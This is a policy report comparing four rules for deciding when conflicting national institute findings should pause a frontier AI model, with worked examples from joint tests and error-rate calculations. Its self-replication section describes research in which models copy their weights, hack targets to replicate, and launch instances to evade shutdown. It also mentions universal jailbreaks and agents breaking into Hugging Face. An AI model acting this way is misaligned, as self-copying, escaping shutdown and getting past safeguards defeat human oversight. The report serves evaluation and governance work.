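# Decision rules for conflicting national findings on whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

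## Capability thresholds, national institutes and the four rules

Several governments now run institutes that test frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, for dangerous abilities. Two institutes can test the same model and disagree about whether it can, for instance, break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The disagreement matters little while the results only inform ministers, but once governments have agreed to pause any model with that ability, they need a rule for whose conclusion counts.

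This report covers four such rules. Under the first, the strictest conclusion binds everyone. Under the second, a majority of institutes decides. Under the third, the institute in the developer's home country has the final say. Under the fourth, one conclusion from any institute is enough, provided it passes a quality test. As far as the public record shows, no group of governments has yet applied any of these rules to an AI model. Evidence on how they would work comes from the institutes' joint tests, recent disputes over access to models, voting theory, and comparable rules in other fields.

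### Thresholds and what should follow from crossing one

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said it will pause, restrict or better protect a model. Most existing thresholds come from developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Nine policies named conditions for halting a release, and eight named conditions for halting development. Lawmakers have started to require thresholds but leave companies to set them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for measurable tiers of risk.

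OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a good example of the wording. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says a model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains the threshold, the company will not deploy a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

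Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier. At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections, including automated filters on dangerous requests and access controls for the trusted users it exempts from those filters. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with each developer making a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to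 cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone.

When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both call first for safeguards, not an automatic pause. OpenAI holds a model back only while those safeguards fall short. Anthropic's original policy was firmer, committing the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that replaced the earlier policies in February 2026. A government that wants a crossed threshold to trigger a pause regardless of safeguards would therefore have to write its own, stricter rule.

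### Who tests, and who can compel

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, with more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, so it depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill has looked less secure since September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when public and company assessments differ. The committee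 listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law.

It is unclear whether Britain will close those gaps. In October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). Yet in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He said Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it made such rules alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The two positions are only just compatible, because a power to inspect is weaker than a duty on every developer to submit its models.

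The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It too works by agreement with developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

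CAISI's parent department, however, can compel companies to act. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar everyone except US nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later in response. The department lifted the directive less than three weeks after issuing it. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) traces these events. The department had used an "is informed" letter, a normally unpublished notice that tells a particular exporter it needs a licence. Just Security called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, though such letters are not new.

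The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, including power over their access to the market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI. Many of these bodies belong to an international network whose members have run joint tests, including one on safety across languages led by Singapore, Japan and the UK.

### Measuring, judging and ordering

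People often treat three separate steps as the single act of an institute "finding a model dangerous." Someone measures what the model can do, someone judges whether the result crosses the threshold, and someone with the necessary authority orders a consequence.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in August 2026 shows that judgement can lag behind measurement even within a single company. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. It also had experts assess the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra produced working attacks on both. But on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026),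 OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI paused and restarted training before it announced the Critical judgement. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. The company cited the early evidence on Astra and an incident in which its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It restarted the large run on 28 August, with new security requirements in place, four days before the announcement.

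Governments divide the work among different bodies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and has the director of the National Security Agency decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". For the third step, the consequence, it offers only a voluntary framework, in which developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release to other partners, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that the June export controls turned this framework into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Those controls were imposed without a published threshold, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter that imposed them "standardless" and its technical basis contested.

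Countries can disagree at any of the steps. They may measure differently. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and an institute that tested only the public version would see it refuse requests that CAISI's version answered. Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and other effort a tester puts into bringing out what a model can do.

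Institutes with identical results may still judge them differently. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and a second institute could reasonably decide that successful attacks on one browser and one operating system are not yet many. In biology, disagreement more often comes from the baseline, because the model's contribution looks smaller against a later one. OpenAI's High threshold compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with the best AI models of 2023.

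Two governments that agree a model has crossed the threshold may still respond differently, because one has no power to stop it or because one is satisfied with the safeguards.

A finding here means an institute's conclusion, reached in the second step, about whether a given model has crossed a given threshold. A finding is adverse if the institute concludes that the model has crossed it, and clearing if the institute concludes that it has not. The four rules are used to reach a decision about a pause from these findings. They cannot correct a bad measurement, and they do not provide the legal authority to carry out the decision.

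### The four rules

A pause can mean halting a model's release, use or further training. In the example below, it means halting release. A recognised institute is one whose findings count under the rule. There are *n* recognised institutes, and $x_i$ is 1 if institute *i* reports an adverse finding and 0 otherwise.

- Under the strictest-finding rule, the most restrictive finding by any recognised institute binds everyone, with no test of its quality. When findings are yes or no, a pause follows if $\sum x_i \geq 1$.
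- Under the majority rule, a pause follows if more than half of the recognised institutes report an adverse finding: $\sum x_i > n/2$. A tie means no pause, and so in effect does silence, since an institute that never got access to the model still counts in *n*.
- Under the home-country rule, the institute of the developer's home country, *h*, decides and the others only advise. A pause follows if $x_h = 1$.
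- Under the single-credible-finding rule, one adverse finding triggers a pause if it passes a stated quality test. With $q_i = 1$ for a finding that passes and $q_i = 0$ for one that fails, the condition is $\sum x_i q_i \geq 1$.

Suppose three recognised institutes, A, B and C, test one model against the same cyber threshold. The developer is based in A's country. B reports an adverse finding, while A and C clear the model. The strictest-finding rule pauses the model. The majority rule does not, because only one of the three institutes reported an adverse finding. The home-country rule does not either, because A has cleared the model and B's finding is only advisory. Under the single-credible-finding rule, the outcome depends on whether B's finding passes the quality test, which might require, for example, that a second team can reproduce B's attack from B's records. The table also covers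 the case in which A reports the only adverse finding.

| Rule | B adverse, passes quality test | B adverse, fails quality test | A (home) adverse, passes | A (home) adverse, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Majority | No pause | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| Home country | No pause | No pause | Pause | Pause |
| Single credible finding | Pause | No pause | Pause | No pause |

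The first and last rules are easy to confuse. In the simplest setting, where findings are yes or no and nobody screens them, every $q_i$ equals 1 and the two rules are identical. The rules differ when findings are screened, as the second and fourth columns show.

The rules can also give different results when findings are graded. Suppose the institutes report levels like OpenAI's, and A puts the model below High, C at High and B at Critical. Under the strictest-finding rule, everyone must treat the model as Critical and accept whatever consequences the governments have attached to that level. A majority supports "at least High" but not Critical, so the majority rule yields High. For the single-credible-finding rule, drafters must have fixed a trigger level beforehand. If the trigger is Critical, the result depends on whether B's finding passes the credibility test. Drafters would also have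 to decide how to treat a statement like OpenAI's of 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, which could be recorded as either yes or no on a yes-or-no form.

A rule can produce a false alarm, which is a pause imposed on a model that has not crossed the threshold, or a miss, which is a failure to pause a model that has. If B is right in the example, the majority and home-country rules each produce a miss. If B is wrong, the strictest-finding rule produces a false alarm, and so does the single-credible-finding rule when the mistaken finding passes the quality test. Both terms apply only if there is a fact about whether the model crossed the threshold, and there sometimes may not be one when the threshold contains a vague word like "many".

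Given the same findings, the strictest-finding rule pauses a model whenever any of the other three rules would. It therefore makes every correct pause that they make, but also raises every false alarm that they raise. The single-credible-finding rule has no fixed place in the order of strictness. For example, if two of three institutes report adverse findings and both findings fail the quality test, the majority rule pauses the model but the single-credible-finding rule does not.

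### What happens without an agreed rule

No international agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to contain any of these rules, or another one for the same purpose. The British committee that examined AISI's powers is still taking evidence on how the UK might help to secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. In its policy, Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their regulation, including their standards of evidence, which suggests that it does not regard them as harmonised now. The companies' thresholds do not provide such a rule either. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that they work as internal triggers for one company at a time, and that nobody has arranged how developers and governments would respond together once a model crosses one. He proposes a registry where developers and governments would file their "if-then" plans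 in advance. This would help governments anticipate conflicts but would not determine whose finding prevails.

By default, each government acts within its own powers, which are very unequal. If B in the example were AISI, its adverse finding would not bind anyone. If A's country were the United States, its government could restrict the model abroad regardless of what B and C had concluded, and the events of June suggest that such an order can make a model unavailable to everyone. For an American model, the present situation is probably closest to the home-country rule, except that the order need not come from the institute that tested the model.

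National findings can conflict only if more than one institute has access to the model. The American framework was still unpublished in October, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, foreign institutes may have no findings of their own to compare with the American one before a model is released.

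## Checking whether two findings really conflict

Two institutes can report opposite findings on a model and both be right, if they tested different versions of it or interpreted the threshold differently. Any of the four rules will still produce a decision from such findings, but it will treat them as conflicting when they do not. Anyone applying a rule therefore has to establish first what, if anything, the institutes disagree about.

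### Six checks, in order

A reader can usually answer the first two questions below from documents. The others tend to need logs and data.

1. Did both institutes test the same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off?
2. Did both apply the same threshold, in the same words?
3. Did both set the same tasks?
4. Did both put in comparable elicitation, including the computing budget?
5. Did both score the results in the same way?
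6. Is the remaining difference larger than the error bars, and does each score lie clearly on one side of the threshold?

This is not an official protocol. It collects causes of disagreement that have come up in the institutes' joint tests and in published disputes.

If the institutes tested different versions or applied different thresholds, both findings can be correct, because they are about different things. If they used different tasks, budgets or scoring, they measured differently, and they can often find out how much this matters by swapping logs and rerunning each other's tests. If the error bars overlap, or one of them includes the threshold, the data do not yet support two opposite findings. Institutes that agree on all six points will have nearly the same results, so any remaining conflict is probably about judgement, such as whether two successful attacks are "many". A failed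 check does not cancel an adverse finding, though. If one institute tried harder and got the model to complete an attack, the other's failure does not show that the attack is impossible.

If two institutes have in effect tested different models, the most likely reason is safeguards. An institute with access only to the public version can partly compensate by getting around the model's refusals. UK AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Finding a jailbreak took ten minutes of expert time for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model is below the threshold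 unless the institute reports how hard it tried to get past it.

Differences in wording are harder to repair. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three developers' policies treat cyber capabilities. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can, for example, automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's test is about what the model can do and Google DeepMind's is about how much harm would follow, so a model can reach the first threshold without reaching the second. If one institute adopted OpenAI's wording and another adopted Google DeepMind's, they could issue opposite findings from identical results.

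Anterola and colleagues propose to translate such thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each route of attack *j*, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success:

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the routes, and adjust AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for downloadable weights.

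Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year by one route, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a publicly released model doubles both the attempts and the success rate, expected harm rises by $30 million to $40 million. If releasing the model only to vetted users cuts that increase to a tenth, it falls to $3 million. The model would then cross a shared threshold of $10 million in extra harm if its developer released it to the public, but not if only vetted users had access. Two institutes that assumed different forms of release would again have answered different questions.

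The method is better at revealing a mismatch than at measuring it. Its cyber inputs are the researchers' own illustrative estimates, and their figure for yearly global cyber losses, about $500 billion, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. OpenAI's Critical level also has no counterpart at the other two companies. For now, governments would do better to give every recognised institute the same text than to translate between texts once a dispute has begun.

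### Bugs and prompts in the institutes' joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes (the first two under earlier names) all ran public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that its American developer, Meta, had released for anyone to download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results.

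One test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. But Singapore got 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's output and to limits on how long the model could reason. After debugging, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

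On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the US scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The score combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. This time the teams had deliberately written different prompts to see how much prompting affected the score, and nobody had made a mistake. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions and did not ask the model to reason.

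Suppose a score of 80 on SQuAD, or 95 on GSM8K, were a danger threshold. The table shows the result under each of the four rules, assuming the American finding passes the quality test of the single-credible-finding rule.

| Scores and hypothetical threshold | US | Singapore | UK | Strictest finding | Majority | Home country (US) | Single credible finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, threshold 80 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.3 | Pause | No pause | Pause | Pause |
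| GSM8K before debugging, threshold 95 | 96.4 | 89.9 | 94.8 | Pause | No pause | Pause | Pause |
| GSM8K after debugging, threshold 95 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 94.8 | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |

On the SQuAD scores, the majority rule clears the model and the other three rules do not. The American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, with margins of error of only 0.3 and 0.4 points, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. The scores differ because the teams elicited the model's answers differently. If the other two teams had rerun the test with the American prompt, they would probably also have scored the model above 80, and all three findings would have been adverse.

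The GSM8K rows are a stronger objection to the majority rule, because correcting a fault in one institute's testing reverses the rule's result. They also show why the sixth check has two parts. The British score has a margin of 0.6, so its range, 94.2 to 95.4, includes the threshold of 95. Read strictly, it supports neither an adverse finding nor a clearing one. But the score itself lies outside the American margin of 0.5, so a small difference remained after the debugging.

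The institutes ran these tests to learn how to test together, using two benchmarks they knew models had probably already mastered, so the results are not findings about danger. The thresholds of 80 and 95 are invented for this example. However, the size of the effects carries over to real thresholds. Scores differed by several percentage points for reasons that a summary of results would not reveal. The institutes discussed registering their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results, and either step would make the checks quicker.

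A later exercise by the same network tried to measure which choices matter when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two anonymised models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode. They started with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, then varied the settings. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that the choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting the teams changed. The stronger model solved about 67% of the Intercode tasks and about 10% of the Cybench tasks. Two institutes that both say they tested "hacking ability" could therefore get very different results because they used different benchmarks, even if they prompted the model in the same way.

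The settings had smaller effects. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although the stronger model had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Adding a worked example to the prompt cut the weaker model's success rate on Intercode from 56.5% to 50.8%. These results came from two models of modest ability, and UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, cautions that a low token limit could hold back more capable models.

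Scoring also mattered. On roughly half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An institute that counts a task as solved after one success will report a much higher figure than one that averages over attempts, even from the same transcripts. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the teams used two other AI models to grade the agents' behaviour. These models disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages they were more lenient than the humans.

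Faults in the test environment were also common. The two agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed, and some of those failures may reflect the machine more than the model. Even the published accounts of the exercise disagree about which model did worse as the teams raised the "temperature", a setting for randomness. The summary says it was the weaker model, and the full report says it was the stronger one. Anyone checking a conflict should therefore ask for the logs.

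### DeepSeek V4 Pro: five months behind or eight

In 2026 the American and British institutes separately published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it five months behind on narrow cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The model did worse in a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, and fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 seven months earlier, and it was not among the best models at cyber tasks.

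Both institutes matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with an earlier model of similar ability and counted the months between the two releases. CAISI matched it with OpenAI's GPT-5, and AISI, on the narrow tasks, matched it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The findings appear to conflict because those two earlier models were released three months apart.

Differences in scope could explain the whole three-month gap between CAISI's and AISI's estimates. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so cyber made up only a fifth of its result, and it estimated the model's cyber score of 32% from a subset of the tasks. AISI tested only cyber, and its two kinds of cyber test gave lags more than two months apart for the same model. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks had a larger effect, since the company's own figures put the model only about two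 months behind. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly, and it had committed to its own benchmarks before seeing any results. If changing the benchmarks can move the estimate by as much as six months, a three-month gap is not surprising.

Token budgets probably explain less, though they differed widely. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens per task on its cyber benchmark, using a weighted count that is not directly comparable with AISI's. AISI allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each on the narrow tasks and 100 million for each run through the network. Each institute gave its comparison models the same budget as DeepSeek's model, so a larger budget narrows the gap only if DeepSeek's model uses the extra tokens better than its rivals do. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of tasks, it still judged DeepSeek's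 model comparable to the same rivals. AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

Neither institute reported whether the model had crossed the threshold, and its lag behind the frontier does not establish this on its own. Governments could infer it from the lag if they knew when the frontier had crossed. If the frontier crossed a year before DeepSeek released its model, the model has crossed on either estimate. If the frontier crossed six months before the release, a five-month lag implies that the model has crossed, and an eight-month lag implies that it has not. The three-month difference between the estimates matters only if the frontier crossed between five and eight months before the release. In that case, the institutes would need to test the model against the threshold itself.

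### Three meanings of self-replication

Some conflicts remain even after the tests are debugged, because the parties define the threshold differently. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, says that two AI systems crossed a widely recognised limit by copying themselves without human help. The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), counts 11 of 32 systems as capable of it. Fudan is a university, not a national institute, so its conclusion would not count under the four rules unless governments chose to recognise it. The dispute is still a useful example because others who tested for the same danger reached much less alarming conclusions.

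Pan and colleagues define self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functions on a device the system can access. They told each system to replicate itself and gave it the login details for a second container, a sealed-off environment on the same server. The system had to log in, transfer its code and the model's weights, install missing software and start the copy. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and responded to a greeting. A system counted as capable if it succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best system succeeded in seven.

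AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, covers a longer chain of events but tests each step separately. It has separate tasks for passing identity checks, buying computing power, obtaining weights, and for the model installing itself and keeping its access. UK AISI reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded in under 5% of attempts on 11 of these tasks, and that by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with the later stages. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without being detected. It adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

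Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether models would replicate unprompted. The researchers put each model in charge of a service on a cluster of machines and told it to keep the service healthy as demand rose, without mentioning copying. They counted launching one new instance as replication. The lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and red means suspending development or deployment. It put no model in red for any risk. For self-replication, it put most models in green and some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in yellow.

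| Tester | What counted as replication | What the tester supplied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A separate running copy, weights included, in one of ten trials | An instruction to replicate and access to the target | 11 of 32 systems capable |
| UK AISI | No single event; success on component tasks | Simplified versions of each task | Unlikely to succeed in real conditions |
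| Shanghai AI Lab | At least one new instance on a cluster, unprompted | Control of the cluster and an operations manual | No red line crossed |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B shows how little of this is about measurement. In their first paper, Pan and colleagues had it copy itself on its own machine in nine trials out of ten. At Shanghai AI Lab it launched new instances in all ten. The success rates nearly agree, yet one team declared the red line crossed and the other did not. The laboratory's scoring explains part of the difference. Its safety score is

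$$\Phi = 1 - SR \times (0.5 \times OSR + 0.5 \times ARC)$$

where *SR* is the share of trials with at least one copy, *OSR* the share in which the model made more copies than the task needed, and *ARC* the total number of copies on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always copies itself but stops when the job is done scores much better than one that carries on. Pan and colleagues were measuring an ability, while the laboratory was measuring an ability together with a lack of restraint.

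The two teams also disagree about what a copy is. Fudan's researchers mainly chose models with downloadable weights, because a system that relies on a company's servers cannot take its model with it, and the company can shut down the original and the copy together. Shanghai AI Laboratory included models that run on company servers, such as Anthropic's Claude, and counted new instances of them as copies even though no weights had moved. Some of its replications would therefore not count under Fudan's definition, although its overall verdict was milder.

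Even a single experiment can support both answers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an update to the laboratory's work, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic process to repeatedly shut down a model's instances. The model could keep its service running only by setting up a new, separate deployment. Qwen2.5-72B launched new instances in 80% of trials but never escaped shutdown. This result is an adverse finding if the threshold is defined as "launches a copy", but a clearing one if it is defined as "escapes a shutdown".

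Fudan's researchers tested different models than OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, so their results do not contradict the companies' reports that their own models could complete only a few of the steps. The researchers suspected, perhaps correctly, that the companies had elicited their models' capabilities poorly, and published their own agent software so that others could check.

Later work has included the step that Fudan's researchers skipped. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models had to break into the target before copying anything to it. Each target had a single easy flaw and no defences. An open model small enough to run on one high-end graphics processor succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%, though Claude was copying a Qwen model's weights and not its own. In one run, copies attacked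 further machines across three continents with no human help. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the company had removed some security steps from these tests.

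AISI was judging older models in 2025, so these results do not show that it was wrong, but nobody should cite its conclusion as a clearing finding on a model of late 2026. The experiments produced an adverse result, under laboratory conditions, for a threshold worded as "can break into a weakly defended machine and install a working copy". They leave open whether a model "can spread across defended networks without detection". Testing cannot settle which of those thresholds should trigger a pause, so governments have to choose the wording before a dispute arises. They cannot just borrow it from the largest developers. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped replication from the thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on replication.

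### Kimi K3: one finding instead of two

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, avoided conflicting findings by testing a model together. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released the model, Kimi K3, and planned to publish its weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives their joint conclusion that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, and above GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model.

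The assessment combines ExploitBench with the 32-step network that AISI had used on DeepSeek's model. ExploitBench's 41 flaws come from the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on any of them, while the best models did so on an average of 20. In the network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

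Joint testing settles most of the six checks in advance because the institutes use the same tasks, budget and scoring method, but it did not settle all of them here. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards but left Kimi K3's in place, although these did not stop it from attempting attacks. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider error bar than the estimates for other models.

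The shared conclusion compares Kimi K3 with other models and does not mention a threshold. Even if it did, the institutes could still have disagreed about whether the same data showed that the model had crossed it. Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it initial access. An institute that asks whether the model can complete the attack at all would find that it had crossed the threshold, while one that requires success in half of the attempts would find that it had not.

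Drafters also have to decide whether a joint finding counts as one vote or two. If two of three voting institutes report jointly and their finding counts as two votes, it is a majority on its own. If it counts as one, a disagreement with the third institute produces a tie and therefore no pause. Joint testing can also hide errors. In 2024 the three institutes discovered the fault in their GSM8K testing because their separate scores did not match. Two institutes that share their software from the start could repeat the same mistake without noticing. It would be safer for each to run the tests separately first, and for both to publish their original scores next to the reconciled one.

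## Calculating how often each rule gets it wrong

An institute's findings can pass all six checks and still be wrong. The institute may fail to elicit an ability that an attacker would find, or mistake an AI model's lucky run for a real skill. Whichever rule governments choose will let some of these mistakes affect the final decision, and a simple mathematical model gives an estimate of how many.

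Every input to this calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured the error rates of any institute. We assume there are three recognised institutes and that one AI model in ten has crossed the threshold. If a model has crossed, each institute has a 70% chance of reporting an adverse finding. If it has not, each has a 10% chance of reporting one. We also assume that the institutes err independently, so among models that have crossed, or among those that have not, one institute's finding doesn't help predict another's. Finally, we assume that they report honestly, although a government with a stake in the result might not.

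### From one institute's errors to a rule's errors

Under the strictest-finding rule, a crossed model avoids a pause only if all three institutes miss it. The chance of that is 0.3³, or 0.027, so the rule detects 0.973 of crossed models. An uncrossed model avoids a pause only if all three institutes clear it. The chance of that is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the false-alarm rate is 0.271, nearly three times that of a single institute.

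The majority rule needs at least two adverse findings. Exactly two can occur in three ways, depending on which institute dissents:

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.784 \qquad 3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The home-country rule has the same rates as its one institute, a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. For comparison, a rule that required all three institutes to report adverse findings would have a detection rate of 0.343 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

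All of these except the home-country rule are cases of one formula. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used it to study how many members of an organisation should have to approve a project. If *n* institutes each report an adverse finding with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* adverse findings is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

The terms "hierarchy" and "polyarchy" are easy to apply backwards. In a hierarchy every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Approval here corresponds to releasing a model, so the strictest-finding rule is a hierarchy, even though a single institute can trigger the pause.

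The table applies the rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 have crossed the threshold.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Share of pauses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | 0.973 | 0.271 | 3 | 244 | 29% |
| Majority | 0.784 | 0.028 | 22 | 25 | 76% |
| Home country | 0.700 | 0.100 | 30 | 90 | 44% |
| Unanimity | 0.343 | 0.001 | 66 | 1 | 97% |

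Under the strictest-finding rule, about seven pauses in ten would be mistakes, because models that haven't crossed the threshold are much more common than models that have. The majority rule does better than the home-country rule on both kinds of error. The home-country rule would match it only if the home institute were much better than the other two, with a detection rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate below 3%.

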